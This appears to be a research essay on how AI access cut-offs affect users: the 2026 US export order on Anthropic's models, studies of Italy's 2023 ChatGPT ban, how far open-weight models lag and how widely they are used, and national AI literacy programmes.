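The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government didn't publish the letter at the time, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed its existence to the press.

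*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the legal grounds for the letter. The department relied on a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. It took two new positions, treating an AI model itself as a controlled item and use of the model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had taken the opposite view of software that people use remotely. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

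On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. The public had had access to it for three days before losing it for nearly nineteen.

The product was slightly different when access returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. The company also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and computing power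 for testing them. Users had no part in negotiating this outcome, which Bove (2026) describes as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### Who the order affected and what they had left

The government controlled what hundreds of millions of people could use by writing to one company, without having to find or persuade the users. Skill with AI didn't affect who kept access. Even knowing how to build models didn't help Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom had presumably worked on the models the order barred them from using. They knew far more about building such systems than almost anyone, but the company held the weights and had to obey the order.

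Most users probably lost little, because good substitutes remained. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes that Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. If a programmer got $1,000 a month of value from Fable 5 and could get $900 from Opus 4.8, she would lose $100 a month, or about $60 over the nineteen days, since switching between one company's models takes almost no effort. These figures are invented, but a small loss is plausible because few people could have reorganised their work around Fable 5 in three days.

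The partners using Mythos 5 may have lost more. Anthropic says this model finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other. A security team that was using it to look for weaknesses in a bank's software had no equal replacement for at least two weeks. Other models could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report, but they may not have been able to do everything Mythos 5 could.

The June order was therefore a mild test, because it covered only two of Anthropic's models and users could fall back on the company's others. If it had covered all of Anthropic's models, users would have had to open accounts with a competitor and reconnect their agents. If it had covered every American developer, they would have been left with foreign models and any models they had already downloaded. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government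 also asked OpenAI that month to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence about whether mass dependence would make a government hesitate. The American government took a popular company's best public model away from its own citizens, and nothing suggests that their reliance on it held the government back. But the model was three days old, and users could switch to a good substitute with one click.

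None of these accounts measures what happened to people's output. For that, the best evidence comes from Italy.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It held that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI disabled access in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after addressing the authority's concerns.

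Italy's ChatGPT ban was useful to economists because Italians hadn't chosen to stop using it. When people give up a tool voluntarily, those who stop may be the ones who needed it least. The ban hit everyone in the country at once, so researchers could use public GitHub records to compare Italian software developers with those in neighbouring countries. Under this method, called difference-in-differences, if activity fell by 10% in Italy and by 4% in France over the same weeks, the researchers would attribute roughly 6 percentage points of the fall to the ban.

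The earliest results came within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, looking mainly at releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban, about half the average of 2.4%. The drop had disappeared by the middle of the week. Broader measures of activity didn't change significantly, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation.

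Kreitmeir and Raschky also found signs that Italians were getting around the ban, usually with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52 points higher in Italy than expected without the ban, and it was about 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by over 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers briefly produced less because they were busy trying to regain access to ChatGPT. The timing fits this explanation, but searches by the whole Italian public don't reveal what particular programmers were doing.

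Knowing how to use a VPN protected people in Italy in 2023 because OpenAI was still running ChatGPT for the rest of the world. It would have been useless in June 2026 because Anthropic had switched the models off everywhere. The Italian authority could make a foreign company block people in Italy, while the American government could give a company on its own territory an order about users in every country.

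### Which developers gained and which lost

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first paper, whose main finding was a sharp fall in releases, with a larger one that has a different main finding. For the larger paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they followed 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. They counted users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced.

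The less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. On an average day about 23% of them did some productive work on GitHub, and the ban raised that share by about 2 percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers' overall output did not change significantly, but their chance of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points, against an average of 2%. That drop was barely statistically significant.

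To explain the gain, Kreitmeir and Raschky point to errors that beginners don't notice. They cite Kabir and colleagues, who found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and that users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. If this is the reason, losing the model helped people who could get code out of it but couldn't judge the code. Kreitmeir and Raschky couldn't test this, and they accept that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction.

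*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a later study, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. It compared Italy with France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 users from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. It matched Italian developers with similar foreign ones and counted the projects they started, the changes they saved and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. The Italian total fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2%, and in the four weeks after access returned it was still about 8% below where it would have been without the ban.

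Bonabi and colleagues found no significant change in the output of intermediate developers (the middle half by account age) or advanced ones (the quarter with the oldest accounts), but their estimates can't rule out a loss for either group. The estimated change for intermediate developers is a 5% fall, with a margin of error from a fall of about 11% to a rise of 1%. For advanced developers it is close to zero, with a margin of about 8 or 9% either way.

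| Study | Time compared | Newer accounts | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Two working days before and after | No significant change in releases | Fewer releases |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Four working days before and after | More output, and more of it accepted | Fewer issues closed, little other change |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 15.2% | No significant change |

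The first version is weak evidence of a difference between old and new accounts, because its two estimates were close together and both imprecise. The other two studies conflict over newer accounts, and that disagreement is harder to dismiss.

Study length can't fully explain why the two results differ. When Bonabi and colleagues used only the first week of the ban, output for all developers together fell by 8.7%, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change over nearly the same days. The way the studies grouped developers by experience doesn't explain the difference either. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced half must include many people whom Bonabi and colleagues would call intermediate. But Bonabi and colleagues' estimates for novices and intermediates are both negative, so combining those groups wouldn't produce the rise that Kreitmeir and Raschky found among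 less experienced developers.

The studies' results may differ partly because they measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper mainly records whether a developer did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues count how much each developer did in a week. Suppose a developer usually saves ten changes on Monday and none for the next three days, but during the ban she saves one change a day on three days. Her output has tripled by the first measure and fallen by 70% by the second. Kreitmeir and Raschky also checked the number of actions and still found a gain for newer accounts, but they used a logarithmic scale, which gives very busy developers less weight than Bonabi and colleagues' method does.

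Some of the 1.2-point rise during the ban could have been a return to normal. When Kreitmeir and Raschky tested their result by pretending that the ban had started a week early, they found that the acceptance of changes by less experienced Italians fell by 0.6 points in the week that serves as the baseline for the real result. The test showed no such dip in the amount of output, so a return to normal can't explain the whole gain.

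On the whole, Bonabi and colleagues' study is the better guide to what a beginner loses in a month, because its eight weeks of earlier data give a steadier baseline than four days. Researchers could test the explanations by applying both measures to the same developers over the same weeks.

The papers also differ on what alternatives Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but according to the launch dates Bonabi and colleagues give, neither was available in Europe until after the study ended. GitHub Copilot was available, but it cost money and could then only complete blocks of code. If many developers had switched to it, output should have fallen less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2% in those and by 8.5% in the others. Bonabi and colleagues consider that gap too small to suggest much switching,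 but it is consistent with some developers having switched.

### Programming experience and skill with AI

All three papers measure "experience" by how long someone has had a GitHub account, which is a rough sign of programming skill. None of them measured how good anyone was at using ChatGPT. They would class a developer who had programmed for fifteen years without ever opening ChatGPT as advanced, and a student who had mastered it in four months as a novice. The results therefore don't show that people skilled at using AI cope better when they lose it.

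A long-standing programmer can write the code herself, so if she used ChatGPT, she already had a good alternative to it. Bonabi and colleagues' results therefore support the idea that being able to do the work without AI protects people, but they can't show whether skill with AI does. If the novices who relied on ChatGPT most were also the best at using it, their skill may have made the loss worse, but the data don't show whether it did.

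The researchers couldn't see who was using ChatGPT, so their figures are averages over users and non-users. If 40% of Italian developers had been using it, a 6.4% fall across all of them would mean a 16% fall among users (6.4 ÷ 0.4). Experienced developers may have seemed unaffected partly because fewer of them had been using ChatGPT, so fewer lost access to it.

Bonabi and colleagues also measured learning by counting the programming languages that developers used for the first time. That number fell by 8.4% overall during the ban and by 15.2% among intermediate developers, with no significant change among novices or advanced users. They take this as evidence that ChatGPT helps people learn skills. But someone can publish a project in a new language without understanding the code, and ChatGPT makes that much easier. So the fall could mean that Italian developers learned less, or that fewer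 of them attempted things they couldn't have done alone.

The Italian ban came when ChatGPT was four months old. Programmers typically asked it questions and pasted the answers into their own work. They still had to assemble the program themselves, so they could continue most of their work without the model. Vibe coders, who leave most of the programming to the model, could do much less without it. The 15% fall among novices in 2023 therefore probably underestimates what similar people would lose today, though we can't tell by how much from studies of the ban.

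### Four days without language models

A more recent and much smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), was done at KAIST, a South Korean university. It asked heavy users of language models to avoid them for four working days, keep a diary and then give an interview. The researchers recruited eleven people and dropped one who didn't follow the rules. Of the remaining ten, six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher.

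Unlike the June order, this study cut off every supplier at once, so it tests dependence on language models in general. Participants found ordinary web searches laborious and misjudged how long tasks would take. The English teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Others lowered their standards, and a graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Some put tasks off until the study was over, which was sensible because they knew it would last four days, but wouldn't work if a supplier had gone for good.

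The users also noticed benefits. Several understood their work better because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and felt the results were more their own. Some asked colleagues or friends for help, which they had been avoiding because they saw it as a burden on others, and two found people more helpful than the models.

Oh and colleagues report that all ten participants thought language models had held back their own skills. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. He had plenty of practice with AI, but it had left him with little ability to work without it. These are the participants' own impressions, and nobody measured their skills before they started using AI or their output during the four days.

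Oh and colleagues chose people who scored high on dependence, so the study can't show how common such dependence is or whether using AI caused it. The study had no comparison group, and all the participants lived in South Korea, which has the second-largest number of paying ChatGPT users in the world. People were also free to decline, so the study probably missed the worst cases. One undergraduate said she wouldn't have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

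## Whether open-weight models give skilled users an independent supply

Neither the Italian ban nor the June order could have switched off an open-weight model already on a user's computer. How much this protects skilled users depends on what it takes to run such a model, how well it does their work, and whether someone will release a better one later.

### What it takes to run one

To run an open-weight model on their own machine, people need a copy of the weights and a program that does the model's arithmetic. The main source of weights is Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts over two million models. One widely used program is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 so that Meta's LLaMA models would run on ordinary computers. Meta's own software was written for a type of Nvidia graphics card that then cost $1,599 or more (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026, *Open at the Edge, Captured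 at the Center*).

Gerganov's program relied on compressing the weights, which programmers call quantisation. Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the compression works by rounding. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, sixteen values spaced 0.1 apart cover the whole range, and a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. The model's answers may get a little worse, but the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. For a model with 7 billion weights, or parameters, the sum is

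$$7 \times 10^9 \times 4 \text{ bits} = 28 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.5 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} = 3.5 \text{ GB}.$$

Real files are somewhat larger, and the program also needs memory for the conversation, but a laptop with 16 GB can run the compressed model. Without compression, the weights alone would take up 14 GB.

The best open-weight models are very large. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB at 4 bits each. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz, and would take up 1,400 GB at the same precision. Data-centre processors often have 80 GB of memory each, so Ergo would need seven of them and Kimi K3 eighteen. A company or a university department can afford that, but hardly any household can.

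Memory speed also limits how fast a model runs locally. The processor has to fetch weights from memory for each token (a word or piece of a word), and in much local use this takes longer than the arithmetic. If a laptop's memory delivers 100 GB a second, it can read the small model's 3.5 GB about 28 times a second, which limits the model to about 28 tokens a second. Ergo uses only about 55 billion of its weights for each token, but that is still 27.5 GB, so a machine with the same memory speed and enough room for the whole model would produce fewer than four tokens a second.

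Few users have to compress models themselves. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt other developers' models. One group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. With a ready-made file and a desktop program, running a small model takes little more skill than installing any other software.

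People who want a large open-weight model but lack the hardware can rent access from a hosting company. Because the weights are public, many companies can host the same model, and a customer who leaves one can switch to another. Her prompts will work as before, which isn't guaranteed if she switches to a different owner's model. Renting access requires no building skill. It protects her well against a developer that raises its price or closes her account, but less well against a government that orders every host in the country to stop.

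### How far behind they are

Raschka measures how many days open-weight models trail proprietary ones. He finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest proprietary leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

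The best American open-weight model was Ergo, 177 days behind. It scored the same as Claude Fable 5, which the US government had withdrawn in June. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, so Americans who wanted a downloadable, American-made equivalent of Fable 5 had to wait almost six months.

Epoch AI's newest general estimate, published in May 2026, put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies with the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of spatial reasoning about IKEA furniture. A year earlier, Epoch AI's general estimate was three months.

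Some of these figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

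People limited to a home computer face a longer lag. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

A lag in months doesn't show how much work a user would lose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes closer by using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI can complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. Mozilla puts the open models 4.4 months behind, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

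$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

When the closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours. If the lag in months stayed the same, the closed model would reach 24 hours five and a half months later and the open one about 14, so the difference would grow from 5 hours to 10. A user with enough long tasks would then depend more on the owner, even though the open models were no more months behind. But Mozilla also estimates that the open models are improving faster, with task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the open models would catch up in about eleven months. The rates may not hold, and a small change in either would move that date a long way.

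Many users have no twelve-hour tasks to give an AI. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and it quotes an investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries. For a firm that uses AI to summarise letters and extract figures from invoices, an open model may already be worth about as much as the owner's model, but a firm that hunts for software vulnerabilities is in a much worse position.

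### Who uses them

OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models, has the best public figures on what people choose when switching is easy. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31% of the service's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the same data, says seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers are in China. Those seven had 83% of open-weight tokens over the year, and DeepSeek alone had 46%.

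The Chinese lead on OpenRouter began before the June order. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in Akimitsu's snapshot of 20 July, barely a month after Anthropic had switched off Fable 5, but they were not new to the top. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, a Fortune report published four days after the order, noted that demand for Chinese models had already overtaken demand for American ones, and that Chinese companies made the four most-used models of the previous week. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 30 consecutive weeks of Chinese leadership up to 22 November, which means the run began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the order.

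Price explains more of the trend than fear of a cut-off does. By Gordon's figures, a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. American companies had been moving to Chinese models for some time. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the Chinese share of their tokens at roughly 60% in July, up from under 10% a year before. The Chinese share did not keep climbing after July. In the last eight weeks of OpenRouter's data, the leading Chinese developers had 87% of open-weight tokens. Open-weight models had 73% to 78% of all tokens in November, which gives those developers 64% to 68% of the total, about the same as in Akimitsu's snapshot. The order may still have led some customers to switch sooner. Weekly shares from May to July, split by country of customer, would show whether it did.

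The token counts also overstate how well open-weight models can replace closed ones. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. If they supply 22% of the tokens, customers are paying roughly ten times as much per token for them as for open models. These customers could switch to a cheaper model by changing a line of code, but they evidently don't think it would be good enough for some of their work. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, says open models are in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible.

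OpenRouter's data leave out the general public, firms that buy directly from a model owner, and everyone who runs a downloaded model at home. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter to measure open-model use, arguing that its user base is limited and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. Counting tokens also skews the figures towards automated software. In October, the average request from an AI agent carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. In November, agents sent 79% of the tokens but made only 21% of the requests.

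Almost none of this use is strictly independent, either. Someone who sends requests to DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter depends on OpenRouter and on whichever company hosts the model. She does gain a choice of hosts, and 131 of them now supply models through the platform.

### What expert researchers do

Researchers who study language models are among the most skilled AI users, and many can run and adapt models themselves. If such skill led people away from the owners' models, their papers should reflect that. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* by examining 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language and computing. They used an AI model to extract the name of every model used in each paper, and a manual check of 100 papers found the extraction about 95% accurate.

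Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 53.6% used at least one open-weight model. Some used both. Of the papers that used one of these closed models, 95% used OpenAI's.

Experts with good alternatives still used the owners' models about half the time, and when they did, the models nearly always came from the same owner. That share is high for people who had alternatives, but it doesn't prove that they depended on the owners. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether GPT-4 has a political bias has to use GPT-4. The audit also records only whether a model appears in a paper, so a team that used a closed model once to grade some answers counts the same as a team whose whole experiment depended on one.

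Of the closed-model papers, 34.3% used at least one model version that its owner had shut down by June 2026. The share rises to 71.6% when versions marked for retirement are included. For 1,348 papers, every model from the three companies was gone, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. The researchers' expertise made no difference. A newer model can help with the next experiment but can't confirm what an older one did in 2023, so switching models doesn't help researchers check an old result. A team that had used open weights and kept the file could still repeat its work.

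Yet when the models became unavailable, researchers moved to newer ones and kept publishing, but they could no longer check their own past results. That matters a great deal in science. It matters less to a shopkeeper, though a bank or hospital that has to explain an old decision could have the same problem.

The audit also suggests how much hardware limits skilled users. Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of the open-weight models whose size Dong and colleagues could identify, and the median was 8 billion, so experts mostly work with models that would fit on a laptop once compressed. In 2026, use of models above 70 billion parameters was still concentrated in a few institutions, more so than use of closed models.

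Differences in wealth between countries also seem to matter. In each year's figures, countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was 10 percentage points higher had 20% to 33% more GDP per person. Use of closed models had the weakest relation to wealth. This is only a correlation, but an obvious explanation, which Dong and colleagues also give, is that a paid service doesn't require local computers to run the model. The researchers with most reason to want independence from foreign owners may be the least able to afford the computers that open-weight models need.

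### The software between the weights and the user

Even a free model on a person's own computer needs a program to run it, and Lee and colleagues argue that control has been moving to whoever shapes that program. One of the main programs is llama.cpp, which popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio also rely on. Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 contributions that llama.cpp accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Individuals made about 65% of them in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, which also runs the main library of open models.

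Hardware makers have different reasons to take part. Nvidia dominates the market for AI processors in data centres, but a program that runs on many kinds of hardware lets Apple, Intel, AMD and Huawei make their own chips useful for AI. By March 2026 llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware. Nvidia has also put more effort into Vulkan, a shared standard meant to work with any maker's graphics chips, and by 2026 the company made about half of llama.cpp's Vulkan contributions. One of these added support for a feature that only Nvidia's chips have, and another contributor soon asked whether a version for all chips could follow.

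Model owners do little of the work of making their models run on home computers. Among the 69 model families with at least five contributions each, the typical owner made no contributions, and owners together did 6.7% of the work. The core team did about a third, and people whose employer Lee and colleagues couldn't identify did nearly as much. A developer can therefore publish weights and leave that work to outsiders.

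The evidence for a shift in who does the work is good, but it doesn't fully support the claim about control. A falling share doesn't mean that individuals left. In an invented example, if they made 65 of 100 contributions in one quarter and 180 of 600 in a later one, their share fell to 30% while their contributions nearly tripled. The code's licence also lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, so if Hugging Face started to favour its own service unfairly, other programmers could continue developing the existing code without the company.

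They would have to find the time, though, which gives Hugging Face some influence. It can decide which new models its staff support first and where llama.cpp looks for models by default, but it can't switch off a copy that someone has already installed. If it moved the core team to other projects, new models would take longer to reach home computers, and someone else would have to pay for the maintenance. This influence is much weaker than a model owner's power to end access for everyone in an afternoon.

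### Copies that nobody can recall

The strongest argument for open weights is that publishing them is irreversible. Gordon notes that people who download a model can get around both its developer and any government that wants to restrict it. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, made this argument in June, saying that frontier intelligence shouldn't be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Z.ai was promoting an open-weight model that week, but it was right that published weights can't be withdrawn. A downloaded model also can't change without notice, as hosted ones sometimes do.

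The same permanence means no one can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

But downloaded weights do not change. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because 29 days had passed. A translator whose clients are satisfied may be able to use an ageing model for years. But the model becomes less useful to a team defending a bank's software as attackers obtain newer models, even though it works as well as it did on the first day.

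Skilled users can fine-tune an existing open-weight model for their own language or trade, which covers many needs. Rebuilding the model from scratch is much harder, even with enough chips, because developers often don't disclose enough about their training data. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models that disclose their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Users therefore rely on the developers for any large improvement, and a developer can stop releasing its weights. Meta's models were the most widely used open-weight ones in the language papers that Dong and colleagues audited, yet Epoch AI's data list Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through the company's service. By October Meta seemed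 to have changed course again, since Lambert (2026) included the Muse family among open-weight models in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard.

Whether developers keep publishing open models depends largely on money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls the long-term future of open models more a question of economics than of ability. Any company may host published weights, which protects users but also lets other companies compete with the developer on price, making it harder for the developer to pay for the next model. Axios reports that Nvidia is expanding its family of open models in the hope that they will increase demand for its chips. In Teece's terms, Nvidia owns the scarce complement, the chips, so it can afford to give the models away, while a company that sells only models has less reason to do so.

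Governments could also interfere with future releases. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. China could also restrict exports, which would affect far more users because Chinese developers supply over four-fifths of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter.

Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how far a Chinese restriction would set users back in time. Existing copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep working, so users with the hardware to run it would lose nothing immediately. The best American open-weight models are about three months behind the Chinese ones. If American companies kept publishing at their present pace, their models would pass the last Chinese release about three months later, and from then on users would have open models roughly six months behind the frontier instead of three. If American companies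 also stopped publishing, the gap would keep growing.

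## Whether AI training and everyday use build independent competence

A rival supplier, or an open-weight model on a laptop, helps only people who know how to use it. Governments now pay for national AI training, and many citizens also practice a lot without supervision. Only some of what they learn would still be useful if their current model disappeared. How much depends on who teaches them and how they use AI on their own.

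### What three countries teach

Estonia's programme, AI Leap, began in 2025 with all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools, about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers. Apolitical's case study, *AI Leap*, reports that between 64% and 90% of students already used tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, often just to get an answer quickly. The government wanted to change that habit, so OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu adapted ChatGPT into a learning app. When a student requests an essay, the app responds with questions about what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the developers keep testing the app against them. The pilot year had a budget of €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private partners.

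A student who just wants a finished essay can still use the ordinary ChatGPT. Before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that the developers had found students didn't want to use the app. The 900 or so who tested it in autumn 2025 were more positive, and said they liked getting questions instead of answers. By March 2026, two months after the national release, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, so weekly users were fewer than one in five of the 20,000. Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI, whose model the app runs on, are running a randomised trial of how the app affects learning, with results due in late 2026.

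The Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu assessed the risks of AI Leap for the foundation that runs the programme. Four of the twelve risks in AI Leap's summary concern dependence on a supplier. A price rise could strain the state budget, a service failure could interrupt teaching, and an app controlled by an outside provider could convey values that conflict with Estonia's. The fourth risk is that an app built with Estonian skills and infrastructure might be worse and less secure than one on a foreign cloud, which would leave Estonia without a good alternative. Estonia could end up with students who think well for themselves in a school system that can't easily do without OpenAI. The programme also gives teachers premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, but both suppliers are American.

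The United Arab Emirates, which leads Microsoft's AI adoption figures, made AI a school subject from kindergarten to grade 12 in the 2025–26 school year. According to Gulf News' *UAE schools to introduce AI curriculum in new academic year*, computing teachers cover it in their existing course, so it takes up no extra hours. Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Launches First National AI Curriculum in Schools* says it will reach nearly a million students. That seems high for public schools alone, since most pupils in the country attend private ones.

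The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces introduction of AI as curriculum subject in UAE schools* (2025) describes three stages. The youngest children compare machines with people, older pupils design their own AI systems and learn about algorithms and bias, and the oldest practise writing instructions for AI in simulated real-world situations. On paper this covers all three kinds of skill, including building, which the other two programmes leave out. A twelve-year-old who trains a program to tell cats from dogs may learn how a model's behaviour comes from its data, but she is still very far from being able to build a replacement for ChatGPT. A syllabus is also weak evidence of what pupils can do.

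In February 2026 the Emirati education ministry prohibited pupils under 13 from using generative AI tools and banned the tools from exams, according to Education Middle East's *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students* (2026). Younger pupils are therefore supposed to study how AI works before their school lets them use a chatbot. In Estonia, most students were already in the habit of using AI before they received guidance on it.

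The American programme is for workers as well as students, and it's much looser. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) sent an AI literacy framework to state workforce agencies, community colleges, apprenticeship agencies and other training bodies. Girdley's *U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy* lists its five areas: understanding AI principles, exploring uses, directing AI effectively, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. Evaluating outputs is judging skill, and none of the five is building skill. (It is one of the four frameworks that Lund and Teel criticised for stopping short of governance.)

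The framework creates no legal requirements, according to Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*. What a worker learns therefore depends on who provides the course, which may well be a company that sells an AI product. In 2025 more than 60 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed a White House pledge to provide AI teaching materials, tools and training for young people. Their courses may be excellent, but a supplier has a strong reason to teach people to get more out of its product and little reason to teach them how to stop using it.

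### The European duty

The European Union went further and made AI literacy a legal duty, which it has since weakened. From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy among employees and others who act on their behalf, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

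A firm could presumably comply by offering a reasonable course, even if half its staff learned very little from it. The change is understandable, because a guaranteed level would have meant testing everyone. The duty also covers only the people who operate the systems, so it provides no training for a job applicant rejected by one.

### Programmers learning a new library

Daily use teaches most adults more than any course does, and it can also affect the skills they would need without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this second effect on 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete, correct code on request.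 Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

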